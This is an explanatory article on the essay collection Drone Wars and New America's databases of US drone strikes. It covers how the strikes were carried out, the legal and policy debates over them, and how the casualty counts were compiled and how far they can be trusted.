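# Drone Wars (2015) and New America's Data on Armed Drones

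## What are Drone Wars and the New America drone databases, and where did they come from?

*Drone Wars: Transforming Conflict, Law, and Policy* is a collection of 22 essays about armed drones, edited by journalist Peter Bergen and human rights specialist Daniel Rothenberg. Cambridge University Press released it in December 2014 with a 2015 copyright date. The book grew out of a partnership between Arizona State University (ASU) and New America, a Washington think tank formerly called the New America Foundation. New America also built two databases. Its strike database lists US drone and air strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and later Somalia, with low and high estimates of the deaths. World of Drones, which shares its name with a chapter of the book, tracks which states and armed groups have, are developing or have used armed drones.

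### How a crew flies a drone from another continent

An armed drone is an aircraft that carries weapons and has no crew on board. People fly it by remote control, sometimes with software doing part of the flying. The American campaign that the book mostly discusses relied on two models, the Predator and the larger Reaper. A Reaper has a wingspan of 66 feet, cruises at about 230 miles an hour and carries Hellfire missiles and guided bombs, according to *MQ-9 Reaper*, a 2015 fact sheet from the Air National Guard's 178th Wing.

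The crew consists of a pilot and a sensor operator, who works the cameras. They are usually far from the aircraft. A launch team at an airfield near the fighting controls the Reaper during takeoff over a direct radio link, which needs a clear line of sight. A crew in the United States then flies the mission by satellite, and the launch team takes back control for the landing. The crew watches live video from daylight and infrared cameras. A laser on the aircraft can mark a target for a laser-guided missile or bomb.

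Fresh Air's *Jane Mayer* (2009), a radio broadcast, illustrates what this meant in practice. P. W. Singer, who studies military robotics and later wrote a chapter of *Drone Wars*, told the programme about a Predator pilot who spent 12 hours directing attacks and 20 minutes later was at the dinner table, asking his children about their homework. Jane Mayer, a reporter for The New Yorker, described the death of Baitullah Mehsud, the head of the Pakistani Taliban, on 5 August 2009. A drone hovered over his father-in-law's house in Waziristan, in Pakistan's tribal areas on the Afghan border, and sent back live pictures of Mehsud lying on the roof. Once the CIA was sure who he was, it fired a couple of Hellfire missiles. By Mayer's account, the agency had needed 16 strikes over 14 months to kill him, and the earlier attempts had probably killed several hundred people.

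### The CIA's strikes and the military's

The United States ran two drone programmes with much the same aircraft. Mayer called the military's programme an extension of conventional warfare. It operated where American troops were already fighting, mainly in Afghanistan and Iraq, and reporters could visit its crews in Nevada. The CIA's programme was covert and extended to countries where the United States was not officially at war, including Pakistan, an ally where it carried out most of its strikes.

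*Washington's Phantom War* (2011), a *Foreign Affairs* article by Bergen and his New America colleague Katherine Tiedemann, described some of the ways this difference affected people in the areas being struck. Military lawyers checked the Pentagon's strikes against the laws of war, and the military tended to pay compensation when it accidentally killed civilians in Afghanistan and Iraq. Nobody outside the CIA knew what checks the agency applied in Pakistan, and families there had little recourse.

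But the military's Joint Special Operations Command also hunted people on secret lists, often together with the CIA. In *The CIA and Targeted Killings Beyond Borders* (2011), Philip Alston, a law professor and the United Nations' investigator of unlawful killings until 2010, objected to the contrast between an open military and a secret CIA. He judged the command "at best minimally accountable" too.

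Arguments about these strikes often use the terms "targeted killing" and "signature strike". A targeted killing is a state's deliberate killing of a selected person who is not in its custody. This is close to the definition in Alston's (2010) *Statement of U.N. Special Rapporteur on U.S. Targeted Killings Without Due Process*, which adds that the practice is lawful only in exceptional circumstances, usually in armed conflict. In a signature strike, operators order an attack on people whose names are not known because the group's behaviour looks like that of militants. This fits Alston's definition badly, since the attacker has not selected a specific individual beforehand.

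Bergen (2013), in Senate testimony also titled *Drone Wars*, called signature strikes a hallmark of President Obama's campaign. About a third of the strikes in Pakistan under President Bush killed a militant leader, compared with fewer than 13 percent under Obama up to April 2013. Most of the dead were low-ranking fighters or people taken for fighters, which is a major reason their identity became so contentious.

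The programme had started small, with unarmed American drones tracking al-Qaeda in Afghanistan in the late 1990s. The Bush administration armed them after the attacks of September 2001, and in November a strike near Kabul killed Mohammed Atef, al-Qaeda's military commander. A year later, a CIA strike in Yemen killed a suspected planner of the USS Cole bombing, along with an American citizen. The CIA's campaign in Pakistan began on 17 June 2004 with a strike that killed the Taliban commander Nek Mohammed (Zenko, 2014).

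The strikes in Pakistan were rare for four years. In the summer of 2008, the Bush administration stopped telling Pakistani officials when a strike was imminent and stopped waiting for their agreement. According to *The Drone War* (Bergen and Tiedemann, 2009), the time between finding a target and firing on it dropped from many hours to 45 minutes. The number of strikes rose from six in the first half of that year to 28 in the second, and Obama increased the pace again.

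All this required the United States to change its legal position. Presidents Ford and Carter had issued executive orders banning assassination in the 1970s, and before September 2001 the United States had publicly opposed Israel's killings of Palestinian militants. After the September 11 attacks, the government held that terrorists were combatants in a worldwide war, so killing them was combat rather than assassination.

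### Why outsiders had to do the counting

The American government did not say whom it had killed in Pakistan, as governments normally do to some extent in wars they acknowledge. According to Mayer, officials would not disclose who ran the programme, who was on the target list and how a person got there, where the battlefield ended, or the names or numbers of the dead. The location of the crews also had to be inferred. Mayer thought that they sat in northern Virginia, near CIA headquarters, while Bergen and Tiedemann wrote the same year of a squadron in Nevada.

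Pakistan's leaders protested against the drone programme in public while cooperating with it in private. According to a cable that later became public, Prime Minister Gilani told American diplomats in August 2008, "We'll protest in the National Assembly and then ignore it." Both governments wanted to be able to deny the arrangement. As late as November 2010, Bergen and Tiedemann wrote in *The Drone wars* (2010) that the White House had never officially acknowledged the programme.

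Some members of Congress did know about it, and Mayer found that those on the intelligence committees supported it. Alston complained that none of this oversight produced anything the public could verify. The public was left with press coverage, which often depended on leaks from the CIA itself.

The leaked figures were no help because they could not be reconciled. In December 2009, an anonymous American official told The New York Times that the strikes had killed "just over 20" civilians in less than two years. A few weeks later, Pakistani authorities said the strikes had killed more than 700 civilians in 2009 alone. Each side had an obvious reason to favor its own number, and neither published a list of strikes that outsiders could check.

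Reporters also struggled to establish who had died, even when the target was famous. Mayer said that 11 people died with Mehsud, including his wife, her parents and seven bodyguards. In a paper published the same week, Bergen and Tiedemann mentioned only his wife and her father. The CIA had filmed that strike, and the whole Pakistani press had covered it. There was much less evidence about attacks on unnamed men in remote compounds.

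### The first counts

New America's earliest published total appeared in *The Drone War*, a New Republic article of June 2009. Bergen and Tiedemann made a rough estimate from press reports that drones had killed around 600 people in Pakistan since 2006. They declined to divide the dead into militants and civilians, saying that militants lived among the population and wore no uniforms.

Four months later, Bergen and Tiedemann did divide the dead into militants and civilians. *Revenge of the Drones*, published on 19 October 2009, was the first full count, with 82 strikes since 2006 and between 750 and 1,000 dead, roughly a third of them civilians. The militants still wore no uniforms, but Bergen and Tiedemann now used only a fixed list of news organisations and linked to the individual reports in an appendix, so that a sceptic could look up any strike and dispute the count.

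That figure entered a debate in which estimates differed widely. The counterinsurgency experts David Kilcullen and Andrew Exum had written in The New York Times that 98 percent of the dead were civilians. The Long War Journal, an American blog that follows militant groups, had put the share at 10 percent. Bergen and Tiedemann rejected both. Their own estimate was only as reliable as the newspaper reports it came from, but they showed how they had reached it, which neither government did.

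In February 2010 Bergen and Tiedemann followed it with *The Year of the Drone: An Analysis of U.S. Drone Strikes in Pakistan, 2004-2010*. The paper opened with the bombing of an American base in Khost, in eastern Afghanistan, on 30 December 2009, in which a Jordanian doctor killed seven CIA officers and contractors. He had given the agency information for some of its drone strikes but was working for the other side. The year in the title was 2009, for which Bergen and Tiedemann counted 51 strikes, compared with 45 in the whole of Bush's presidency.

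The people who built the database wanted a true civilian death rate for moral reasons and because the law forbids indiscriminate attacks on civilians. They also thought that a better understanding of the strikes' benefits and drawbacks might make them less controversial in Pakistan, which shows that they were not campaigning against the programme. In their 2011 article they asked for more openness and for the military to take over from the CIA, and they expected the strikes to go on.

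By then the count had become a public online database, which the researchers called "open-source" because they drew it entirely from published reports. Channel 4's *Can CIA drone attacks on Pakistan succeed* (2010) called it the best public collection of data, though not definitive. The researchers kept revising it, including the older entries. Their count of strikes under Bush went from 45 in the 2010 paper to 44 in 2011 and 48 in Bergen's 2013 testimony, which also covered Yemen.

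### The conference and the book

The book grew out of "Drones, Remote Targeting and the Promise of Law", a one-day conference that New America, ASU's law school and the American Society of International Law held in Washington in February 2011. Judging by ASU News' *Washington, D.C. law conference to be streamed live at ASU*, its four panels covered the effects of drones in South Asia, the law of war, policy, and the future of war. The four parts of *Drone Wars* follow nearly the same plan. Several speakers became contributors, including Singer, the Air Force's general counsel Charles Blanchard, and David Rohde, a New York Times reporter whom the Taliban had held captive for seven months while drones flew overhead.

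Rothenberg said before the event that there had been "a striking lack of public attention to the legal aspect of drones". He pointed out that the US military applied law rigorously and involved teams of lawyers in its targeting. Alston's article of that September was mostly about the CIA, so it contradicts Rothenberg less than it may appear to. In much of the early dispute over whether drone strikes were lawful, the two sides were describing different programmes.

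Bergen and Rothenberg write in the acknowledgements of *Drone Wars* that the decision to make a book was made shortly after the conference. Many of the essays are versions of talks given there, and the book took almost four years. In 2013 the law professor Rosa Brooks posted her chapter, *Drones and Cognitive Dissonance*, as part of a forthcoming volume that still had the conference's title. The finished collection includes legal and political essays and first-hand accounts, one by an anonymous drone pilot. It also has two chapters of data by Bergen and Jennifer Rowland, a New America researcher, one on the CIA's strikes and one on the spread of drones around the world.

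### The people, the money and the institutions

Bergen had written four books about al-Qaeda and was CNN's national security analyst and a vice president of New America. Rothenberg had a background in human rights law. He designed and managed rule-of-law projects in Afghanistan and Iraq from 2004 to 2010, then became the founding executive director of the law school's Center for Law and Global Affairs, one of the units behind the conference.

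Junior colleagues did most of the counting. The editors credit Tiedemann and Andrew Lebovich with the original work on the databases. Megan Braun, who also wrote a chapter of the book, improved them substantially, as did Fatima Mustafa, Farhad Peikar and Annie Osborne. Rowland, Bailey Cahall and Emily Schneider contributed to the wider drone research, and Nick McClellan built the web infrastructure. The editors thank three foundations, Smith Richardson, Open Society and the Carnegie Corporation, and the advisory council of New America's security programme for funding. They write that they could not have maintained the databases without this support.

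In early September 2014, shortly before the book appeared, the two institutions formally named their partnership the Future of War project, with Bergen and Rothenberg as co-directors (New America, 2014). According to ASU News' *ASU partners with New America on Future of War*, New America's staff and fellows managed the project, and ASU guided it through a new unit, the Center on the Future of War. The project's team included Kilcullen, by then a senior fellow at New America, whose 98 percent figure Bergen had rejected five years earlier.

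In 2023 ASU replaced the Center with the Future Security Initiative, which covers security more broadly than war alone and has the backing of the university president's office. Bergen and Rothenberg still run it. It has more than 65 faculty, fellows and staff, teaches an online master's degree in global security to about 200 students, and houses the Small Wars Journal, a publication on irregular warfare. Drones remain one of its many subjects. According to the Future Security Initiative's *2025 Annual Report* (2025), its researchers applied that year for funding to study how non-state groups use drones. New America's half of the partnership is now its Future Security program.

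The strike database is still in use, although the campaign that prompted it has ended, at least in Pakistan. The last entries for that country date from 2018. New America's *Quietly, Pakistan Wages a Deadly Drone Campaign Inside Its Own Borders* (2025) records that The New York Times drew on the database in June 2025 for the history of American strikes there.

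## What do the book's authors argue, and where do they disagree?

Part I of *Drone Wars* describes drone strikes and the people who live with them, Part II covers the laws of war, Part III covers policy, and Part IV covers the future of war.

The authors' main disagreements are spread across these parts. Ulrike Franke, who reviewed the book for the military journal Parameters, thought it well suited to teaching, partly because the contributors contradict each other on whether drones are revolutionary and whether the American strikes are legal. The order of the chapters can make these disputes hard to follow. A legal essay on whom a state may kill appears in the part on the future of war, about 180 pages after the other legal chapters. That part also includes a shopkeeper's account of living under the drones in Waziristan.

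The publisher also prints four admiring endorsements, which are advertising rather than reviews. In one, Anne-Marie Slaughter, New America's president, wrote that the book "raises more questions than it answers" and that it should.

### Is the armed drone a new kind of weapon?

Rosa Brooks, who worked at the Pentagon from 2009 to 2011, thinks the common objections to drones apply to other weapons too. In the draft of her chapter, she takes the objections one by one. Bows also let people kill from a safe distance, and a church council banned the crossbow in 1139, at least for use against Christians. Alston and Hina Shamsi of the American Civil Liberties Union had warned of a "PlayStation mentality" among drone crews. Brooks replies that cruise missiles already carried cameras in the first Gulf War, and that drone crews see far more of their victims than bomber pilots do. She quotes a CIA operator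 who watched men playing with their children and later saw their bodies carried out of the house. She also cites an Air Force study that found that 29 percent of drone pilots suffered from burnout and 17 percent were clinically distressed.

Brooks's reply on civilian deaths is weaker. She writes that drones kill civilians at no higher a rate than most other means of warfare, and "almost certainly at a lower rate". She names piloted aircraft as the fairest comparison, but her figures for air attacks in Afghanistan run from 15 civilians killed per combatant in 2007 to one civilian killed per ten airstrikes a few years later. The first figure is a ratio of deaths and the second is a rate per strike, so they can't be compared with each other or with the drone figures from Pakistan. A strike planned after days of surveillance also differs from bombing in support of troops under fire.

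MERIP's *Liberal Sophistry About Drones* (2012), from a research group on the Middle East, attacked an earlier magazine version of these arguments as a defence of drones. But that is only half of what Brooks argues in the book. The other half is that drones make force too tempting, because they lower three of its perceived costs:

- **Money.** Brooks puts a Reaper at $28 million and a Predator at about $4.5 million, against $130 million for an F-35 fighter. Such prices depend heavily on what one counts (her Senate testimony from the same year has the F-35 at $90 million), but she thinks officials act on the impression of cheapness anyway.
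- **Domestic politics.** No American crew is at risk. The White House could also argue, as it did over Libya in 2011, that without ground troops or sustained fighting it did not need Congress's approval under the War Powers Resolution.
- **Reputation.** Officials expect fewer dead civilians, and so less outrage.

When these costs fall, officials order more strikes, against less important people and in more countries. Brooks doubts that the United States would have intervened in Libya without drones. If she is right, her claim that drones "present few new issues" looks too strong, because a weapon that changes how often a country fights raises an important new issue, even if each strike resembles an ordinary airstrike.

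Megan Braun, a former Rhodes Scholar who had studied drone policy at Oxford, takes the opposing side, but with heavy qualifications. In *Predator Effect*, Braun (2014) ranks combat robots among the most significant technical advances since September 2001, but she finds the talk of a drone revolution both too broad and too narrow. It is too broad because commentators mostly mean the Predator, when the American military alone flies dozens of types of drone for different purposes, and too narrow because they ignore the organisations and policies behind the aircraft, which she thinks may have driven most of the change. Her subtitle describes the effect as "A Phenomenon Unique to the War on Terror". Both authors therefore attribute much of the change to how the United States used drones, though Braun is readier to call the result new.

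Settling the matter would require knowing which strikes presidents would have ordered if they'd had only piloted aircraft, missiles and commandos, and nobody in the book has that evidence. *Over the Horizon Drone Strikes* (2023), a review essay, supports Brooks on the mechanism, which is that drones keep American casualties low and so let the president use force abroad without involving Congress. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, later began a series on how 16 years of heavy drone use had affected decisions about force. The first paper, *Weird Birds*, describes work on how senior policymakers think about drones. Their recollections may be self-serving, but they are closer to the evidence needed than prices and casualty ratios are.

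P. W. Singer's chapter is about what its title calls the "five deadly flaws" in how people talk about new military technology. Judging by Bergen and Rothenberg's index, his subjects include the hubris of designers, monopolies over new technologies, and how culture influences attitudes to robots. He also discusses how to apply ethics to machines in practice, which Brooks mostly doesn't address because she sees little to object to in the machines.

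Charles Blanchard (2014), the Air Force's top lawyer until 2013, complains in *This Is Not War by Machine* that people are arguing about the wrong thing. He considers attack a less critical part of what remotely piloted aircraft offer, and he rejects the idea that they take humans out of the conflict. The title of the anonymous drone pilot's chapter, "It Is War at a Very Intimate Level", makes the same point. Blanchard's complaint applies to much of the book, which Michael Boyle, in International Affairs, found "admirably balanced" between supporters and critics of drones but largely about targeted killings. One exception is the chapter by Michael Waltz, a Special Forces officer, on how troops in Afghanistan used drones.

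### Is it lawful to kill people away from a battlefield?

The American government justified strikes in countries such as Yemen by claiming that it was in a worldwide war with al-Qaeda and its associates, and that it was defending itself against an imminent attack. Brooks accepts that either argument could justify a killing, but she objects to how far the government stretched them.

Brooks starts with a case from peacetime. In 1976 Chilean agents killed the exile Orlando Letelier with a car bomb in Washington, and Americans called it murder. In a war, however, a state may kill enemy fighters without a trial. The law can hold both rules as long as people agree on when there is a war, where it is and who is fighting in it. Anyone could check these facts in Libya, but only a few officials can check them in the war on al-Qaeda's unnamed "associates", because the evidence is secret. In her Senate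 testimony, *The Constitutional and Counterterrorism Implications of Targeted Killing* (2013), Brooks concludes that the government's claims about who is a combatant are "entirely non-falsifiable". She is arguing that nobody outside the government can tell whether the strikes are legal, not that they are illegal.

The self-defence argument depends on the word "imminent". A Justice Department paper from 2011, which later leaked, held that the government could call a threat imminent without clear evidence of a specific attack in the near future. Its reasoning was that al-Qaeda's leaders were always plotting and the government might not know of every plot, so it could treat any operational leader as an imminent threat. In her written answers to senators, *Questions for the Record for Rosa Brooks* (2013), Brooks explains that the law also requires a killing in self-defence to be necessary and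 proportionate to the danger, and that officials cannot judge either if they know nothing about the attack they are preventing.

William Banks, a national security lawyer at Syracuse University, covers the law more systematically. According to Bergen and Rothenberg's index, his chapter compares targeted killing with assassination, then takes up Congress's 2001 authorisation of force, the laws of war and human rights law. He also discusses replacing that authorisation and agreeing a drone treaty with other countries. Brooks, by contrast, told the senators that she favoured repealing the authorisation, which covers those responsible for September 11 and those who harboured them. She doubted that it could stretch to al-Shabaab, a Somali group with mainly local and regional aims, but she saw no need for a broader one, since a president can already act against an attack that really is imminent.

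Tara McKelvey's chapter is about Harold Koh, a lawyer who criticised the Bush administration and later had to defend drone strikes publicly as the State Department's legal adviser under Obama.

Even in a war, an attacker has to decide who belongs to the enemy. Brooks uses the example of a cook in her answers to the senators. A uniformed army cook is a lawful target in wartime, even while he is cooking or asleep, because he is a member of the enemy's forces. A civilian cook is not, unless he takes a direct part in the fighting. Al-Qaeda's members wear no uniforms, so it is unclear which rule applies to a man who cooks for them.

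Samuel Issacharoff and Richard Pildes, law professors at New York University, build their chapter on what they call "individuation," the shift from fighting a uniformed mass to identifying particular people as enemies. If a state claims the right to kill someone for what he personally has done, it needs evidence about him and a way to check that evidence before it fires.

Brooks does not think signature strikes are always unlawful, though they look like the clearest violation of that idea. An attacker can be nearly certain that a group is preparing an attack without knowing anyone's name. She rejects the assumption that every man of military age in an area is a fighter, but allows for cases such as an isolated training camp that is closed to everyone else. On this view, the evidence has to be about what people are doing, and a name alone adds little. The CIA's secrecy kept outsiders from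 determining whether its evidence met that standard.

David True, who teaches religion at Wilson College, approaches drone strikes through just war theory, which asks when a war is justified and how to fight it rightly. Paul Bracken of Yale reports True's observation that strikes increased even as just war theory was getting a great deal of attention on American campuses. True draws on the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr, who argued that self-interest influences theories of just war. A powerful country's reasoning about just war is therefore unlikely to restrain it.

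There is some evidence against such pessimism, part of it from True himself. True (2014), in *Disciplining Drone Strikes*, notes that the Obama administration was sharply reducing strikes and tightening its rules while the critics were complaining. This shows that the policy could become more restrained, though it doesn't prove that the critics caused the change. *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes* (2022) reports a survey experiment on how the public judges strikes. Neither how a country used strikes nor how it limited them was enough on its own to explain what people considered legitimate. The public seems to make finer moral distinctions than it would if voters cared only about American casualties.

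### Would military control make the strikes accountable?

Bergen and Tiedemann were among many who wanted the military to take over the CIA's drones. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Transferring CIA Drone Strikes to the Pentagon* argued that the change would make strikes more transparent and legitimate, and would let the CIA concentrate on intelligence. By its count, the United States had carried out roughly 420 targeted killings away from battlefields.

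In *A Move Within the Shadows*, the human rights specialist Naureen Shah (2014) disputes the premise that the military would run drone strikes openly. Under military control, strikes outside Afghanistan would go to the Joint Special Operations Command (JSOC), which had already worked alongside the CIA in Yemen. Shah argues that JSOC differs from the ordinary military in its culture, its record of human rights abuses and its doubtful respect for the laws of war. Her chapter discusses Camp Nama, a prison in Iraq. If JSOC and the CIA are becoming more alike, as she thinks, moving the drones from the CIA to JSOC may change little.

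An article in the legal publication Lawfare gives a concrete example of her worry. Under one possible arrangement, the CIA would fly a drone while it searched for the target, and JSOC would take over the aircraft just before firing. The strike would then count as military even though the CIA had done much of the work behind it. So a transfer should be judged by whether anyone investigates strikes afterward, publishes the results and compensates the families of people killed by mistake.

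To get that sort of evidence, Brooks proposed a non-partisan commission of retired officers, intelligence officials, diplomats and human rights experts, with access to classified files and ideally the power to summon witnesses. It would examine a sample of past strikes and publish its broad conclusions. The commission could find out whether officials followed their own rules and whether JSOC was any more careful than the CIA. But it could not settle whether the United States was at war in Yemen, because lawyers could agree on every fact about a strike and still disagree about that.

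Shah and Braun both discuss oversight by Congress, but no chapter is mainly about it. The book has even less on money, with only one page listed in the index for the financial cost of drone strikes, in Brooks's chapter. Civilian deaths get more attention, including a chapter by Sarah Holewinski of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, though she mostly calls for better information.

### Do the strikes weaken militant groups?

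David Rohde, who wrote the chapter "My Guards Absolutely Feared Drones", saw how militants reacted to drones during his captivity. In Lawrence Freedman's summary in Foreign Affairs, the drones terrified the militants and disrupted their operations but could not change the balance of power on the ground, so Rohde did not consider them a long-term solution. Freedman thought the first-hand accounts made the collection especially valuable. Rohde saw only one group of captors, but he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the effect of a weapon he thought would not win the war.

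Brooks is more worried that the strikes make things worse. She argues that terrorist groups usually fade when the people around them stop helping them, and that strikes that anger those people may produce more recruits than they kill, an effect usually called blowback. She quotes a military acquaintance who called drone strikes "a tactic in search of a strategy".

Christopher Swift, a lawyer who teaches national security at Georgetown, went to Yemen in 2012 to look for evidence of blowback, the theory that drone strikes help al-Qaeda recruit. Al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch had tripled to about 1,000 members in three years while American strikes increased. Swift's chapter covers the same ground as the findings he published in Foreign Affairs that summer. He interviewed 40 people from 14 of Yemen's 21 provinces, including tribal leaders, Islamist politicians and clerics, according to his account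 quoted in Hot Air's *No, drone strikes aren't "creating terrorists"* (2012). Most came from rural areas, and some were fighting al-Qaeda themselves. According to *Is 'Drone Blowback' Really a Fallacy?* (2012), a sceptical reply, none of them attributed al-Qaeda's recruitment to the strikes. They said that al-Qaeda attracted recruits with money and a sense of dignity.

This is useful evidence against the idea that recruits joined simply for revenge, but it is weaker than it looks because Swift's sources were mostly local leaders explaining why other people had joined. Someone fighting al-Qaeda may prefer to think that its recruits joined for money. And if the group tripled in size during the campaign, the strikes did not stop its growth, whatever the recruits' motives. emptywheel's *The Real Blowback* (2012) raised a different objection, that strikes might do harm by causing instability.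 Strikes that help to disrupt an area could make a militant's salary more attractive, even if no recruit mentions drones.

Swift's chapter, *The Boundaries of War?* (2014), opens with Yemen's president, Abd Rabbuh Mansur Hadi, who publicly endorsed the American strikes during a visit to Washington in September 2012. Swift presents him as an unlikely advocate of American power, given his country's politics. Brookings' *Is the U.S. Drone Program in Yemen Working?* treats such cooperation as part of the problem. It argues that al-Qaeda's message had little appeal in Yemen for many years, but that the strikes then showed Yemenis how readily their leaders would give up sovereignty and their citizens' security.

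The best evidence for Swift's side comes from Pakistan. In Lawfare, the political scientist Aqil Shah described interviews with 167 well-informed adults from North Waziristan, the most heavily struck district, and a police survey of 500 detained terrorists. He found no direct link between strikes and recruitment, and pointed instead to political grievances and the state's own sponsorship of militants. Butt (2019) reviewed the longer version of this research and welcomed it in a field that produces "more heat than light". The police survey reached militants, which Swift mostly had not done. But they came from Sindh, in the south, far from the strikes, so the survey is better evidence about blowback across Pakistan than about villages the drones had hit.

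A stronger test would compare recruitment in similar districts, some struck and some not, before and after the strikes. Mitt Regan, a law professor, has since surveyed the existing research in his book *Drone Strike*. He argues that the debate had suffered because people failed to assess considerable evidence on how strikes affect terrorist groups and civilians.

### What did people near the strikes think of them?

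In Pakistan, a much-cited 2009 survey by Al Jazeera and Gallup found 6 percent support for the strikes. The Pakistani journalist Saba Imtiaz (2014), in *What Do Pakistanis Really Think About Drones?*, accepts that polls showed overwhelming opposition but thinks they don't show people's different reasons for it. Some cared about the deaths, others about legality or Pakistan's sovereignty. As Bracken puts it, Americans agonised over whether Congress should vote on the strikes, and Pakistanis over sovereignty. In 2010, leaked American cables made the resentment worse by showing how closely the two governments had cooperated, which Imtiaz calls collusion.

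Many Pakistanis had no opinion of the strikes because they had not heard of them. In 2010 polling analysed by Lawfare, 43 percent had heard nothing about the strikes, and only 35 percent knew even a little. The political scientist Christine Fair and two co-authors argued that 40 percent of Pakistanis who were aware of the strikes supported them. A columnist in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn attacked this claim. The two sides disagree less than it seems, because if 35 percent of Pakistanis knew of the strikes, 40 percent of that group is about 14 percent of the population.

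Anger about drones is also hard to separate from anger about other US actions. The New York Review of Books cites Pew polls in which the share of Pakistanis with an unfavourable view of America rose from 63 percent in 2008 to 80 percent in 2012. Drones probably contributed, but those years also included the raid that killed Osama bin Laden and the arrest of Raymond Davis, a CIA contractor who had shot two men dead in Lahore. Imtiaz covers both events in her chapter.

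Some of the anger rested on misperceptions of the strikes. Silverman (2024), in *Factual Misperceptions in the US Drone Campaign in Pakistan*, concludes that the campaign was quite precise but that Pakistani society largely saw it as indiscriminate. Greater accuracy may therefore not be enough to reduce resentment.

People under the drones could live in fear even if they knew that the strikes were aimed at militants. In *No One Feels Safe*, "Adam Khan" (2014), a 37-year-old who sells medical supplies in the bazaar at Miran Shah, in North Waziristan, hears the drones humming overhead. He isn't afraid of them as such, since he belongs to neither the Taliban nor al-Qaeda, but he fears standing next to the wrong car when a missile hits it. Other residents told interviewers that they had taken their children out of school or were afraid to have guests.

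Such testimony can't show how common the fear was. More recent research has used phone records to measure what people did after a strike, including harm that death counts leave out. According to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Hidden Costs of Precision*, American strikes in Yemen caused surges in calls and drove many civilians from their homes, even when the strikes avoided casualties.

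## How did New America count the dead, and how far can the counts be trusted?

New America's researchers relied on press reports, which they did not check, and applied a few rules to turn the coverage of each strike into numbers. In *Decade of the Drone*, their chapter on the CIA's strikes, Bergen and Rowland (2014) argue that a serious debate about drone policy needs "a firm factual foundation", and the database was their attempt to supply one.

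### From news reports to numbers

For Pakistan, the list had 16 outlets: three wire services (the Associated Press, Reuters and Agence France-Presse), four American newspapers, two British ones, five Pakistani outlets including Dawn and Geo TV, and the BBC and CNN. When outlets disagreed about how many people a strike had killed, New America kept a low and a high estimate.

The researchers then labelled the dead. If two or more outlets called them militants and the others used a neutral word such as "people", New America counted them as militants. If two or more explicitly mentioned civilians, women or children, it counted them as civilians. If only one outlet did so, or the reports were too contradictory to settle, it counted the dead as unknown.

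Singh (2013), in *A Meta-Study of Drone Strike Casualties*, describes another rule for reports that "some" of the dead were civilians. If no outlet gave a number, New America assigned a third of the victims in that report to the civilian or unknown column. For example, if a newspaper reported nine dead, "some" of them women, three of the nine would go in that column. The fraction is arbitrary, but anyone with the same articles can repeat the count, which Singh considers an advantage of the method.

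Two news reports of a strike are weak confirmation when they share a source. Grut and Shah (2012), in *Counting Drone Strike Deaths*, a study from Columbia Law School's Human Rights Clinic, explain that the international press could rarely reach the tribal areas. Several outlets often depended on the same few local reporters, who in turn relied on a handful of officials. Law clinics at New York University and Stanford examined the articles behind New America's Pakistan data for January to July 2012. In 74 percent of them, anonymous officials were the only source for the number of militants killed.

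Those officials had a motive to describe the dead as militants. In the IPS article *Report Claims No Pakistani Civilian Deaths from Drones in 2012* (2012), the sociologist Muhammad Idrees Ahmad said that doing so limited public anger. He also said that, according to people in the tribal areas, nobody from the government came afterwards to check. Two newspapers could therefore satisfy New America's rule by repeating one official's claim.

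### The figures Bergen gave the Senate

Bergen presented the results to a Senate subcommittee in April 2013. His table for Pakistan lists 2,003 to 3,321 dead since 2004, including 261 to 305 civilians and 200 to 330 people listed as unknown. He averaged the low and high estimates to get 283 civilians among 2,662 dead, or 10.6 percent. Counting the unknowns as civilians, using their midpoint of 265, raises the share to about 20 percent.

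Which percentage to use depends on how one counts people whose status is uncertain. Lewis and Vavrichek (2016), in *Rethinking the Drone War*, point out that international humanitarian law treats such people as civilians. Under that rule, 20 percent is the better figure.

The midpoints are also quite uncertain. Using the low and high estimates of July 2013, Singh got a civilian share of between 8 and 15 percent, before adding any unknowns. This range isn't a statistical margin of error, because it leaves out deaths that no outlet reported. Because of arithmetic errors, the printed totals for militants and for all the dead are also 18 to 47 higher than the sums of the yearly rows, though this hardly changes the rates.

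Bergen told the senators that civilians and unknowns together had fallen from about 47 percent of the dead under Bush to 16 percent under Obama. He credited tighter White House rules, smaller munitions and drones that could watch a target for longer. But two large strikes in 2006, in which nearly all the dead were civilians, account for much of the Bush figure. The decline under Obama was also uneven. Based on the midpoints in Bergen's table, civilians were about 14 percent of the dead in 2009, 2 percent in 2010, 12 percent in 2011 and 2 percent in 2012.

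Bergen also counted 55 militant leaders whose deaths at least two credible news sources had confirmed, about 2 percent of the dead. He inferred that a programme meant for leaders who were hard to capture had become a "counterinsurgency air platform" that mostly killed low-ranking Taliban. Obama had said in September 2012 that the United States used drones only when it could not capture a suspect before the suspect went ahead with a plot against the country. Bergen thought the real threshold was clearly far lower.

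The 2 percent figure for leaders is more reliable than the civilian rate. Reporters pay the most attention to leaders, and even if New America had missed half of them, their share would still be only about 4 percent. The figure is a less certain guide to the CIA's intentions, because some of the low-ranking dead may have died in attacks on their commanders. The legal charity Reprieve estimated in 2014 that failed attempts to kill 41 named men in Pakistan and Yemen had killed as many as 1,147 other people.

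### Why the rival counts differed

The Long War Journal and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a non-profit newsroom in London, also kept running counts, using much the same press coverage. Bergen gave the Senate their figures alongside his own.

| Count | Civilians killed in Pakistan, to April 2013 | Share of all dead | A single report of civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| New America | 261–305 | 10.6% | Usually goes under "unknown" |
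| Bureau of Investigative Journalism | 411–884 | 16–25% | Raises the high estimate only |
| Long War Journal | 153 | 5.8% | No published rule |

The Bureau generally used the most sources, while the Long War Journal often relied on one or two articles per strike. The Bureau also drew on reports in Urdu, leaked documents, court evidence and its own three field investigations. According to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Our methodology*, its staff entered "0–4" civilian deaths if one source reported four and others disagreed. They also entered a range when reports called the dead "local tribesmen", because fieldwork had often found civilians among people described this way.

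Much of the difference between the Bureau's and New America's civilian counts arises because the two organisations often classified the same deaths differently. Bergen's combined figure for civilians and unknowns was 454 to 637, which falls entirely within the Bureau's range for civilians.

The Long War Journal classifies the dead as militants or civilians, with no column for unknowns, and Singh found almost no account of how its staff choose between the two. Its *US airstrikes in the Long War* warns that exact casualty numbers are hard to establish because militants control the areas struck and little reporting comes out of them.

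Singh suggested treating the overlap between the counts as common ground, since New America's highest estimate of the civilian share of deaths in Pakistan was 15 percent and the Bureau's lowest was 12 percent. This is a reasonable compromise but poor evidence, because both counts rely on so many of the same articles that they will repeat the same mistakes.

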